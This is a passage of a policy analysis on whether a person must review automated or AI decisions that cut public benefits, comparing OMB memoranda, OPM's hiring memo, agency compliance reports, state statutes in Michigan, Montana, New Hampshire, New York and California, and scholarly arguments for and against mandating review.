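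Young's oversight clause let an agency decide whether AI could end a benefit without a person's involvement, but the agency had to review its tools, make that decision and document how it did so. An auditor could therefore ask which decisions the agency had reserved for people. Vought dropped this step and did not define "suitable", so one agency could conclude that an examiner must confirm every termination, and another that checking a monthly sample was enough.

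Both memoranda also call for a fail-safe, a feature that limits harm if something goes wrong. Young required one whenever a person could not step in immediately, and Vought requires one when it is practicable and fits the agency's existing practices. Both give the example of a safety mechanism that has to act at once to prevent harm. Ending a monthly benefit is rarely that urgent. An obvious fail-safe would be to keep paying until someone has looked at the case, but neither memorandum specifies this.

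The phrase "human review" has two meanings in M-25-21. In the appeals clause, it means that a person looks again at an individual's case. In the monitoring clause, it means that staff periodically check the tool's performance, "where feasible". Young required this second kind of review at least once a year. An agency can do such a review properly without looking at any beneficiary's file.

The training clauses are almost identical. Both require agencies to train staff to interpret and act on AI output, but Vought removed Young's reference to automation bias as a problem that training must combat.

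The loss of individual notice probably matters most to someone whose benefit has stopped. Young gave the denial of benefits as an example of when an agency had to tell people it had used AI. The notice had to include a way to contact the agency and any right to appeal. Under M-25-21, a person may have a right to appeal under the program's own rules but never learn that AI was involved, so she would have little reason to ask whether the tool had misread her records.

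Even in 2024, someone flagged by a fraud tool could not insist on a human alternative, and a chief AI officer could waive the opt-out if it would cause the agency undue hardship. Young's requirements were in full effect for only four months before Vought rescinded them, which was too short to show whether the notices or the opt-out helped anyone. Vought then gave agencies another year to put his own version in place.

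The White House said in its *Fact Sheet* (2025) that accountability for AI would follow the existing process for government IT "instead of creating new layers of approvals". The pilot exemption fits that aim. An agency must apply the minimum practices to a pilot only "where practicable". Vought does not limit how many people a pilot involves or how many months it lasts, and he does not bar it from taking adverse actions.

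The waiver test is worded the same in both memoranda, although Clara Langevin's *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) describes the 2025 test as more permissive. Under either memorandum, a chief AI officer could waive the oversight practice itself after putting the reasons in writing, and report the waiver to OMB afterwards.

### What the memoranda leave out

Both memoranda use a legal definition of "agency" that covers only the federal executive branch, so they do not bind states that run SNAP or Medicaid. Young also told federal agencies that they did not have to make her practices a condition of federal grants, though she encouraged them to consider it. USDA issued separate guidance to states on AI. The memoranda also cover AI that a vendor or anyone else uses on a federal agency's behalf.

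Both memoranda also exclude software that runs entirely on rules people wrote. The software that closed Dana's case would fall outside them even if a federal agency ran it, and so would a data match that only compares two lists. A federal agency could let such software end benefits with no reviewer and still comply with M-25-21, although it might break the Privacy Act or the benefit program's own rules.

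The exclusion does not depend on how simple the software is. A basic statistical model that has learned from past cases counts as AI, even if it uses only a few facts. If a rules-based system acts on that model's score, the memoranda cover the part that relies on the score.

A footnote in each memorandum states that the memorandum "does not create rights or obligations for the public". Someone who loses a disability benefit therefore can't win a case just by showing that the agency ignored M-25-21. She would need a claim under the Constitution, the program's statute or the Privacy Act. The records that an agency keeps to comply with the memorandum could still help her, since they may show how the AI contributed to the decision.

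### The principal-basis test

The minimum practices apply only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. Neither memorandum defines the phrase. The word "a" suggests that a decision can have several principal bases, so the AI's output could be one of them even if an official also weighed other evidence.

Vought states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". In a footnote, he adds that AI may play a part in a benefit decision without being high-impact if its output is not actually a principal basis for the result. So even when a person reviews the decision, someone has to find out what that reviewer relied on to determine whether the AI is high-impact.

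Young's presumption covered any tool that would "control or significantly influence" a benefit decision, so a tool that strongly steered caseworkers was included by default. Only the chief AI officer could exclude it, after a documented risk assessment, and OMB had to be notified within 30 days. Read literally, Vought's presumption covers only AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. An "appropriate agency official" can exclude a tool by notifying the chief AI officer in writing that it does not meet the definition, and OMB receives the document on request.

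Two tools at the Social Security Administration show how the test might work. One is Quick Disability Determinations, a predictive model that identifies applications that are very likely to succeed and have medical evidence readily available, so that staff can process them first (Social Security Administration, 2024). An applicant whom the model misses may wait longer, but its score gives no one a reason to deny her claim.

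The other tool, Intelligent Medical-Language Analysis Generation, is harder to classify. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes it as one of the systems the agency wants to enhance to improve disability decisions. Suppose a tool like this picks out the important passages in a 900-page medical file, and an examiner reads only those passages before denying the claim. If the tool left out the one scan that proved the applicant's case, its output would look very much like a principal basis for the denial, even though the examiner made the decision.

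### How OPM's hiring memo would apply to benefits

Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), addressed the question for federal hiring in an August 27, 2026 memo, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. In OPM's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official "independently reviews supporting data, evaluates the decisional logic, and adopts" the work. Kupor writes that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool, because the exemption depends on the official's own review supplying the justification for the decision.

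Under his standard for that review, AI that screens résumés must identify the documents behind each finding, and the official must be able to open them. If officials approve the AI's output without examining the record, that output is a principal basis for the decision, whatever the written procedure requires. The same is true if an official's stated reasons for rejecting an applicant merely repeat the AI's. A score that no one can trace to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers is likely to be a principal basis even after a person certifies it.

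The memo covers only hiring. Kupor presents it as OPM's view, developed in consultation with OMB, and M-25-21 prevails if the two documents conflict. Applying his reasoning to benefits is therefore an inference, and OMB could reject it.

Suppose a federal agency's model compares a man's medical records with the disability rules and recommends ending his monthly payment. An examiner opens the records, applies the rules herself, and cites a recent hospital report in her decision. On Kupor's reasoning, the agency could document this process and treat the model as not high-impact. If she had read only the recommendation and clicked "approve", the model would be high-impact.

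Once the model is outside the category, M-25-21 no longer requires the agency to test it, monitor it for harm, or train the examiner to interpret its output. Without that monitoring, the agency might not learn whether she was still reading the records. It could write a good procedure for independent review, reclassify the model, and never notice that examiners with 60 cases a day had started approving all of the model's output. The man could still appeal under Social Security law, but only after the decision.

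Kupor addresses part of this problem. For résumé screening, he expects agencies to check the AI's accuracy through sampling, especially for findings that would remove an applicant. He also provides model wording under which an agency would revisit its classification if tests or audits showed that the review was not working as documented. But agencies don't have to use that wording, and checking the AI's accuracy does not show how closely officials read the files.

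His reading gives agencies a reason to build a proper review, because a tool that gets one avoids a good deal of extra paperwork. It also gives auditors a more precise standard than "suitable" oversight. An auditor can pull 50 terminations and check whether the examiner's reasons cite evidence from the file or just restate the recommendation.

The reading would offer less protection against a tool that only chooses whom to investigate. In hiring, Kupor generally treats AI that points out missing documents or inconsistencies as outside the category, as long as someone checks any flag that could remove a candidate before acting on it. The same condition would prevent some wrongful benefit cuts, but a model that flagged one group too often could still lead to repeated investigations of its members, even if every final decision was correct.

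### Agencies after the April 2026 deadline

OMB gathers information on compliance mainly through public inventories of AI uses. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, nearly 70 percent more than the year before, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. That total excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it includes tools that agencies have not yet put into operation or have retired.

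OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency with a fully deployed high-impact tool to complete nine additional fields. The fields, most of them multiple choice, cover testing, impact assessment, likely effects, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, an appeal process and public feedback. None records whether a person confirms adverse actions or how often reviewers reject the AI's output, so an agency could complete all nine even if its reviewers approved every case without checking it.

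The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) completed the nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. It also retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. FedScoop's examples from the VA are medical, such as AI that helps review colonoscopy results and breast exams, so the total is weak evidence about how the department handles benefits claims.

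Other agencies made less progress. The State Department gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no one had completed the independent review. The departments of Health and Human Services (HHS), Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories when FedScoop reported. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the 2025 memorandum kept many of the earlier practices, so agencies had been working on them since March 2024.

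The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Those changes may well be right, since neither tool seems to decide anyone's rights, but they show how much depends on the classification. The Small Business Administration, which makes loans, reported no high-impact uses, and its inspector general has since called for better classifications, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

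HHS is the most important case for public benefits because it includes CMS, which runs Medicare. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* reports that the department marked two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact. The share was 59 percent at the VA and 36 percent at the Justice Department. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions. Its low share does not prove that it misclassified anything, because many of its tools may do routine office work. But Langevin points to a planned CMS test of AI in Medicare's prior authorization, the process of approving care in advance, and warns that a wrong flag could delay or deny needed treatment. An auditor could start by asking how HHS classified that test.

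Agencies have made little use of waivers. FedScoop found only one, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where the Energy Department waived independent review of a document search tool even though it had classified the tool as not high-impact. According to Langevin, the Labor Department said in its compliance plan that it does not anticipate any waivers. The National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

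The low number of waivers does not necessarily show good compliance, because an agency can avoid all of the practices by classifying a tool as not high-impact. A waiver removes only the practices it names, and the agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Vought also requires agencies to publish a summary of their classification decisions, but OMB's reporting instructions set a date only for the waiver summaries. A lawyer or auditor who sees a benefit tool labeled "not high-impact" should ask for the written determination and check what the agency wrote in it about the human review.

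That advice applies especially to Social Security, which decides disability claims in very large numbers. The agency posts its M-25-21 compliance plan and inventory on *Super intelligence at Social Security*, a page named after the agency's current term for AI. If the agency relies on independent review to keep a disability tool out of the high-impact category, its examiners will need enough time to read the files. The National Academy of Social Insurance reports in *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits* that its experts warn the agency should not cut staff on the assumption that AI can fill the gap before safeguards are in place.

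## State statutes that require human review

The White House memoranda do not bind states, and most federal program rules let a state choose whether a person or software does the checking. A state legislature can require human review at its own agencies, as Michigan did in 2016 for fraud findings in unemployment insurance. New Hampshire and Montana have since passed broader laws on government AI. New York has twice enacted a human review mandate, but repealed it both times before it took effect. A California bill stalled in committee in May 2026.

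| Law and status | What triggers review | Must review come before the action? | What the reviewer must know or be able to do | If the agency does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MCL 421.62(f), in force | A finding of unemployment fraud | Yes | Examine the facts and decide independently | No set penalty; the claimant can contest the finding |
| Montana, 2-21-104, in force | An AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights or privileges | Not stated | Reject or modify the result | No set penalty |
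| New Hampshire, RSA 5-D:4, in force | An AI recommendation or decision that no one can reverse | Yes | Know the AI's limitations | No set penalty; agencies report on themselves |
| New York, Chapter 674 of 2024, repealed | Use of an automated system to deliver state benefits, or in ways that affect rights or welfare | Not stated | Understand the system, and approve, deny or modify its decisions | No set penalty |
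| California, SB 1248, not enacted | An automated output that suggests a denial or other adverse action | Yes | Not stated | No enforcement scheme |

The three laws in force would have done little to help Dana. Michigan's covers only unemployment insurance, and her case was for SNAP. The other two cover only AI, and the software that closed her case just followed written rules.

### Michigan's rule for unemployment fraud

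From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer program to identify fraud and assess penalties, with disastrous results. The agency then stopped using the program to decide these cases, and only trained staff have made fraud findings since, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency also committed to its new practices in an agreement in a federal lawsuit, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

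The Michigan Legislature put a similar rule into state law with *HB4982*, which became Act 522 of 2016. The act bars the agency from finding fraud "based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy". An employee or agent must first "examine the facts and independently determine" that the claimant or employer deliberately broke the rules. The act repeats this duty in its sections on penalties and on recovering benefits.

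The rule applies to any discrepancy that a computer finds, so the agency can't avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to count as AI. The word "independently" also matters. Of the roughly 50,000 old cases that the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency set out to review, the computer had decided more than 20,000 by itself, but about 28,000 had "some level of staff involvement". A law that required only staff involvement would have allowed the decisions in more than half of these cases.

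The 2016 act also requires the agency to have weekly wage information from the employer to prove fraud from unreported earnings. The agency therefore can't rely on a quarterly total spread evenly across the weeks, the calculation that led to Dana losing her SNAP benefit. If the fraud came to $500 or more, the act let the agency demand repayment plus four times the amount.

The rule does not cover ordinary overpayments, so a claimant accused of an honest mistake has to rely on the Labor Department's 2015 letter to get staff involved. The reviewer can also be an "agent", which may allow a contractor to do the review. If the agency skips the review, the finding still becomes final unless the claimant applies for a redetermination. A claimant who applies would have a strong argument, because the statute makes the review a condition of the finding.

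A later amendment to the *Michigan Employment Security Act*, effective July 17, 2026, requires the agency to consider whether to waive an overpayment on certain grounds before collecting it. One is that the agency made an administrative or clerical error. Another is that the claimant unintentionally gave wrong wage information, and the employer gave wrong information or none. The agency must then send the claimant its decision on each ground, with her appeal rights. This check could spare people from paying for the agency's mistakes, but the amendment does not require a person to do it, and the check comes after the agency has decided that the claimant was overpaid.

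Much of the fraud rule repeats what the federal letter already requires of every state. The state statute is still useful because a new federal administration could withdraw the letter, and the statute would stay in force unless Michigan's legislature repealed it.

### Montana's review of AI decisions

Montana's review requirement covers every state and local government program. *Required review* (2025), in the Montana Code Annotated, says that when an AI system produces a recommendation or decision that "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person", the result "must be reviewed and is subject to rejection or modification" by a suitable official. A decision to end someone's Medicaid would almost certainly qualify.

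The bill that created the law, the Montana Legislature's *Limiting the use of artificial intelligence systems by state and local government* (2025), defines the reviewer as a state officer or public employee with "reasonable training in the uses and limitations" of AI systems and the power to modify or reject the use of the system. A clerk who can only approve decisions does not qualify. The law does not require the reviewer to open the case file, check a second source or write down a reason.

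Montana requires human review only for "machine learning-based" systems. If a machine learning model and a rules-based program both recommended closing a case because of the same incorrect wage record, only the model's recommendation would need human review.

The definitions may also exclude risk scores from review. They list "predictions" and "recommendations" as separate kinds of AI output, but the sentence requiring review covers only recommendations and decisions. An agency could argue that a fraud score is a prediction and needs no review. A recipient's lawyer could answer that a score that puts her client at the top of an investigator's list is a recommendation to investigate him. The lawyer has the better argument if staff routinely act on high scores, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute by adding "predictions" to the review requirement.

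The biggest omission is that the sentence does not require review before the decision takes effect, so an agency could close a case in October and review it in November. A lawyer could reply that no one can meaningfully reject a recommendation the agency has already carried out. That is a sensible reading of "subject to rejection", but the argument is weaker for a decision, because an official can reverse it later.

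Montana also set no penalty, named no agency to check compliance and required no reports on the reviews. Someone who loses a benefit could argue on appeal that the decision was invalid because the agency skipped the mandatory review, but she would need to know that AI was involved, and the law does not clearly require the agency to tell her. It requires disclosure when the public deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot, and when an agency publishes AI material that no qualified person has reviewed. A letter to one household may not count as publishing.

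Montana's law also bars agencies from using AI to classify people by behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics if this results in unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact. This ban may protect some people better than the required review does, because reviews of single files would miss patterns across cases. For example, an auditor could cite the ban if she found that a fraud model flags tribal members twice as often as their neighbors.

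### New Hampshire and decisions that no one can reverse

New Hampshire's law, passed a year before Montana's, is much clearer about when review must happen. The New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the use of artificial intelligence by state agencies* (2024) requires someone "in an appropriate responsible position" who knows the AI system's limitations to review certain results "before the recommendation or decision takes effect". This duty applies only if the result "cannot be reversed" once carried out.

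Agencies and recipients could disagree about whether a benefit cut meets that test. An agency can argue that it routinely reverses cuts by reopening the case and paying what it owes. On that view, hardly any benefit decision would need a review. A recipient can answer that back payments don't undo the harm. If a woman loses Medicaid for two months and misses her chemotherapy, the state can pay her bills later, but it can't give her the treatment in time. The agency's reading fits the text more closely, because the test is whether anyone can reverse the decision, and the text doesn't mention the decision's consequences.

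The statute then lists situations to which "such recommendations and decisions pertain", including limits on a person's "rights and freedoms" and "interpreting and applying the laws of the state". "Such" refers back to decisions that no one can reverse, so the list probably gives examples of where those decisions occur. A lawyer might argue instead that the list makes every decision of these types subject to review, which would bring in many benefit cases.

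The law defines AI as a machine's ability to show "human-like capabilities for cognitive tasks" such as reasoning and learning. This is vaguer than Montana's definition, and an agency would probably use it to exclude software that only compares two numbers. The review clause doesn't explicitly require that the reviewer be able to change the result, although a review before the decision takes effect would be pointless without that power.

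Agencies largely check their own compliance with New Hampshire's law, which contains no penalty. The New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by State Agencies* (2024), the codified compliance section, gave agencies nine months to confirm "to the best of their knowledge" that their systems complied, and to change any procedures that didn't. The state's technology department must publish a yearly report on which AI systems agencies use and what procedures they have put in place. An auditor can use the report to check whether the benefits agency has listed any AI.

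The bill's fiscal note predicted no effect on state, county or local spending. Reading files for a review takes staff time, so either the state expected very few decisions to need review or no one budgeted for the reviewers.

### New York's repealed mandate

New York came closest to requiring human review specifically for public benefits. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, in 2023, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 21, 2024, as Chapter 674. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023) barred state agencies and anyone acting for them from using an automated system to deliver public assistance unless the system was under "continued and operational meaningful human review".

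The act defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process" by one or more people who understood the system's risks, limitations and functions and were trained to use it. These reviewers also needed the authority to "intervene or alter the decision under review", including by approving, denying or modifying it.

That definition sets a higher standard for the reviewer than Montana's or New Hampshire's, because it requires knowledge of the particular system, but it is less clear about what the reviewer must do. The act required review of a "process", not of each adverse action, and did not say when the review had to happen. No court had the chance to decide whether someone had to look at individual cases. An agency might have argued that it was enough for two trained supervisors to watch the system's overall results and step in when something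 looked wrong. A recipient could have argued that the phrase "the decision under review" meant individual cases had to be reviewed.

The act covered software that applies "predefined rules", so an agency could not have avoided its requirements by choosing software without machine learning. But its definition of a public assistance benefit excluded federal programs, even those that the state administers, including SNAP and Medicaid, two of the largest programs. The act also applied to any system with a material impact on a person's "rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare", and a lawyer could have argued that this covered SNAP. The agency would have replied that the legislature had excluded federal programs on purpose.

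The act also required agencies to assess each system for accuracy and bias at least every two years, publish the assessment, and stop using the system if it produced discriminatory outcomes. At least one person responsible for the human review had to sign each assessment. These duties were due to begin a year after the governor signed the act, but none took effect.

| Enactment | Human review | Job protections |
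|---|---|---|
| Chapter 674, December 2024 | Required for systems used in state benefits | Cover state employees |
| Chapter 96, February 2025 | Repealed | Kept, except for a ban on automating future duties |
| Chapter 711, December 2025 | Partly restored, as part of impact assessments | Extended to school districts and public universities |
| Chapter 86, February 2026 | Repealed again | Extended to counties, cities, towns and villages |

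The repeals came through chapter amendments, in which a New York governor signs a bill on the private understanding that legislators will soon pass another to revise it. Chapter 96, the New York State Senate's *Automated Employment Decision-Making in State Government*, removed the definition of meaningful human review and the duty to provide it, and instead required agencies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions, such as hiring and pay. Legislators described some of the original provisions as unnecessarily burdensome, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history by a think tank that favors smaller government.

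Chapter 711 restored the definition and also covered local governments, which would have mattered for benefits because New York's counties handle much of the casework. But it did not restore the ban on using a system without review. The New York State Assembly's *Automated decision-making by government agencies* (2025) mentioned review only in its section on impact assessments, which applied to tools "permitted under section five hundred two" with meaningful human review. Section 502 only required agencies to publish a list of their tools. The matching reference in the 2024 act had pointed to the ban, and the drafters seem to have copied the sentence without the ban itself. Read literally, the new law required an assessment from an agency that reviewed its tool's decisions, but perhaps not from one that used its tool without review.

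No agency had to interpret New York's assessment rules. They would have started in December 2026, but the New York State Senate's *Use of automated employment decision-making tools and artificial intelligence systems* (2026), which became Chapter 86, repealed them in February. Williams reported in *NY Gov. Hochul Signs Bill Requiring Government AI Safeguards* that when Hochul signed Chapter 711, it was unclear whether she and legislators had agreed on later changes. Many summaries of New York law still describe the review duty as if it were in force, so lawyers should check them against Chapter 86 before citing them.

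### Job protection and accountability in New York

The LOADinG Act bill initially covered technology and had no employment provisions for its first year. Gonzalez added them on June 3, 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill. They prohibited agencies from using automated systems in ways that displaced employees, cut their hours or pay, or transferred their existing duties to a machine.

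The unions supported the act as a way to manage AI's effects on public workers. Wayne Spence, the president of the Public Employees Federation, called it "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". Mario Cilento of the state AFL-CIO praised the act's transparency about AI and its "commonsense protections" for state employees. The Professional Staff Congress, which represents staff at the City University of New York, said it had helped draft the 2025 amendments to extend the protections to its members.

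The Manhattan Institute, which quotes these statements, argues that the act turned into a job-protection law. It points out that legislators twice repealed the accountability rules before the rules had bound an agency "for a single day", while the job protections spread to nearly every public employer in the state. In its view, the protections will make government slower and more expensive, because AI saves the most when it takes over routine work.

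The four enactments support the institute's account of what survived. They do not show that the unions traded away human review to get it, and the institute acknowledges that the private negotiations left too little evidence to explain the change. The institute also overstates the law's effect when it claims that the law now blocks almost any productivity gain from AI. The protections apply only to AI that could significantly affect the public, and they exclude basic automation and software that follows fixed rules. The institute has found no formal dispute under the act so far, though it notes that such disputes can take a year or more to become public.

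The surviving job protections may also help people on benefits. If caseworkers now decide whether to end a benefit, an agency may not transfer that duty to an AI system. But the law doesn't require the caseworker to examine anything, so she could legally approve every recommendation. An agency could also give AI a fraud check that no employee has ever done, since the ban on automating future duties is gone. The protections belong to the employees and their unions, so a recipient who loses a benefit would have trouble using them.

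The protections expire on July 1, 2028, according to the New York State Assembly's version of the 2026 bill. New York also keeps a public inventory of AI systems, which should include any that influence eligibility for government benefits, unless they are rules-based. The state's policy on acceptable AI use also calls for human oversight. In April 2025, more than a year after that policy took effect, the state comptroller found that no one had a process for monitoring whether agencies followed its oversight requirements, according to the Manhattan Institute.

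### California's stalled bill

State Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced California's SB 1248 on February 19, 2026, and it was never amended. According to the bill's text and committee analyses, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1248* (2026), a state agency could not have used an automated output as "the sole basis for an adverse service determination" unless federal or state law expressly allowed it. A separate clause would have required review at the right time, with a person checking any output that suggested ineligibility or another adverse action "before any adverse action is taken".

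The second clause did more to protect recipients, because it required someone to look at each case. The bill also required an employee or "another authorized person" to verify outputs that could materially affect services, but it did not define verification. In its analysis, the Senate privacy committee asked what would count as an adequate review and who could do it, and noted that no agency would enforce the bill.

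The bill also had gaps in its coverage. It addressed state agencies, but counties process most of California's applications for CalFresh (the state's name for SNAP) and Medi-Cal (its Medicaid program). It also excluded calculators and databases from its definition of an automated decision system. Software like the program that cut Dana's benefit might still have qualified, since rules-based systems can work as automated decision systems in practice, according to another committee's analysis.

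Cabaldon wanted agencies to use more automation, with safeguards. He argued that software could approve simple cases and leave caseworkers more time for difficult ones. He cited figures showing that Medicaid programs with automation had raised successful renewals by 21.6 percentage points. Those figures support automated approvals, but they don't measure how well a person would catch a wrongful denial.

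Labor unions, including AFSCME California, SEIU California and the state labor federation, opposed the bill. They wanted public employees to be "in command" of these systems and objected that the bill required review only of adverse decisions. They also warned that without a clear standard, each program would review cases differently, and that workers might be blamed for systems they could not audit. The concern about blame is fair wherever caseworkers see only a tool's final result. SB 1248 also lacked the job protections in New York's act, which may help explain why unions opposed it but supported the New York act.

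The bill passed two committees with no votes against it. The Senate Appropriations Committee then held it on May 14, 2026, and it went no further. State officials had estimated that it would cost more than $5.8 million a year, but nearly all of that was for 31 positions in an office that certifies small businesses. The cost to agencies that provide benefits was "unknown, potentially significant".

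California also may not know which systems such a law would cover. A 2023 law requires the state to keep an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, including those that help decide access to health care. The technology department asked more than 200 agencies and reported that none was using or proposing to use one. This is hard to believe of a government this large, and it suggests that a review mandate will accomplish little if each agency can decide that it has nothing to review.

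### Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws

Federal preemption, which overrides state law, is a smaller threat to these statutes than to state laws that regulate AI companies. The House version of H.R. 1 would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove that provision. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for proposing that Congress create a national framework to preempt those laws.

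The executive order directed the drafters of the proposal to Congress not to preempt state laws on "state government procurement and use of AI". Montana's and New Hampshire's review rules fit this exception because they govern the states' own agencies. The exception covers only the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a human review law. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and it would be hard to argue that a state burdens the AI industry by requiring its own caseworkers to review case files.

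SNAP rules generally give a state 30 days to decide an application, and a state law requiring human review can't extend that deadline. A legislature that requires a person to check every automated denial therefore also has to pay for enough reviewers to finish in time.

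## Deciding whether a person must review, and which actions

Reviewers cost money, so a legislator or program director first has to decide whether hiring them would help people on benefits more than spending the money on better software. If they decide to require review, they must then choose which systems and actions the rule covers. A few words in that rule can determine whether a person facing a cut gets a review.

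### The case for a mandate

A wrongful cut can do harm within days. Dana's family needs groceries the week her card stops working, and someone who loses Medicaid may run out of insulin before a hearing officer reads her appeal. If the agency keeps paying for another week while someone checks the record, it may lose a week's benefit and some staff time.

A person can also discover facts the system lacks. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, describes a case in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), although he opposes such a right. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one found the mistake until "one conscientious human being" looked into it.

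Some decisions also call for judgment. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron distinguishes rules, such as a 50-mile-an-hour speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Software can apply a rule, but she argues that agencies should not automate a standard, because a person has to weigh the circumstances. In Florida, for example, caseworkers interviewed people by phone to decide whether hardship justified extending their cash assistance beyond the state's time limit.

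Citron doubts that appeals can make up for a missing review. Poor notices discourage people from asking for a hearing, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer was right. Courts may not help much either. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against its benefit. Citron points out that examining a computer system looks too expensive when a court weighs it against one person's claim, even if the result would correct thousands of other cases. A legislature can take all those cases into account.

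Benefits lawyers and unions have reached similar conclusions from their own work. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) says that these tools often cut benefits unfairly and inhumanely, particularly for disabled people, and that recipients are challenging them in court. California's public employee unions also wanted more human control when they opposed SB 1248.

Citron's best example also shows the limits of requiring human review. From 2004 to 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One of them denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were not in any law. The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations, even though caseworkers reviewed and finalized its results. Citron saw "little meaningful difference" between this arrangement and full automation. She therefore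 asks for other safeguards, including a record of the facts and rules behind each decision and tests that run hypothetical cases through the software whenever policy changes.

### The case against a mandate

Huq compares the total number of mistakes a system makes with and without a reviewer. He argues that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on tasks that either could do, and that a reviewer may overturn correct decisions as well as wrong ones. He cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by changing them. He also points to federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court freed judges from binding guidelines in 2005.

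He thinks reviewing only refusals would not solve this problem. Some people with good claims would never ask for a review, and some with bad claims would persuade a reviewer to approve them. He expects money, education and social class to influence who asks. He adds that if the law already limits which facts count, a reviewer will rarely learn anything that could change the result.

He also thinks that correcting cases one at a time can delay a lasting fix. If a model leaves out an important fact, the agency should add it to the model, and staff may do more good by conducting audits than by reading individual files. He tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. This right would require sound training data and compliance with industry standards. He suggests that software could also spare people some of the shame they feel when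 a stranger judges their request for help.

Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai write in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that human decision-makers forget, tire, and act on bias and racial prejudice, and that groups of officials have their own failings. One caseworker may accept a handwritten rent receipt that another would reject. Software can be quicker and more consistent, but Coglianese and Lai advise agencies to decide case by case whether to use it and to check that it would be a demonstrable improvement over human decisions.

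### How well the arguments hold up

Much of Huq's evidence comes from criminal justice, where a tool predicts what someone will do. But no one needs to predict whether Dana still works at the warehouse, because her former employer can confirm it by phone. A reviewer who calls will almost certainly be more accurate than software that doesn't use information from the employer.

Her case also shows a gap in the argument about fixed rules. SNAP's income limit required no judgment, but the software applied it to the wrong income. Huq accepts that bad records can cause such errors and would rather improve the system. But the warehouse's report was accurate, only out of date, and no audit can make a quarterly wage report show what someone earns this week.

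Huq's concern about who comes forward applies mainly to reviews that people must request. A mandate that covers every adverse action would include Dana whether or not she asked. Huq also warns that a wrong approval can take a benefit away from someone who needs it. This is a real risk for housing vouchers, which run out, but SNAP pays everyone who qualifies. A wrong SNAP approval still costs taxpayers money and can raise the state's error rate.

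The opponents' argument is much stronger when the rule itself is wrong. A Colorado caseworker reviewing one cancer patient's denial would have seen that the system had applied its limit as programmed. Testing can expose this kind of mistake cheaply. According to Citron, a 2007 audit of the Texas benefits system found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases.

Some supporters of human review argue that error counts should not settle the matter. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that no one should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they are projected to be better off. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object that the case for replacing flawed humans neglects the special emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people. These are good reasons to let Dana speak to someone, but they give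 much less support to a mandate under which a reviewer closes her case without calling her.

The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sides with Huq and asks for better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. That standard is demanding because an agency can't show that its software is better than its caseworkers unless it counts wrongful cuts. Huq himself says many of the tools governments now use are highly flawed. He also considers machines unsuited to ethical judgments and questions of cause, which gives both sides a reason to want a person to decide whether someone committed fraud.

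On balance, a legislature has good reason to require human review when a cut depends on a record that may be out of date or on a judgment about someone's conduct. It should also pay for software testing to catch miscoded rules.

### AI alone or every automated system

Three hypothetical cases can show what a draft law would do.

- Ray lives alone and receives SNAP. A clerical error puts him in the federal death records, and a data match reports him dead.
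- Denise mails her Medicaid renewal form on time, but the agency has not scanned it. When the deadline passes, software closes her coverage.
- Luis lives in a rooming house and claims unemployment insurance. A predictive model gives him a high fraud score because 11 other claimants share his address.

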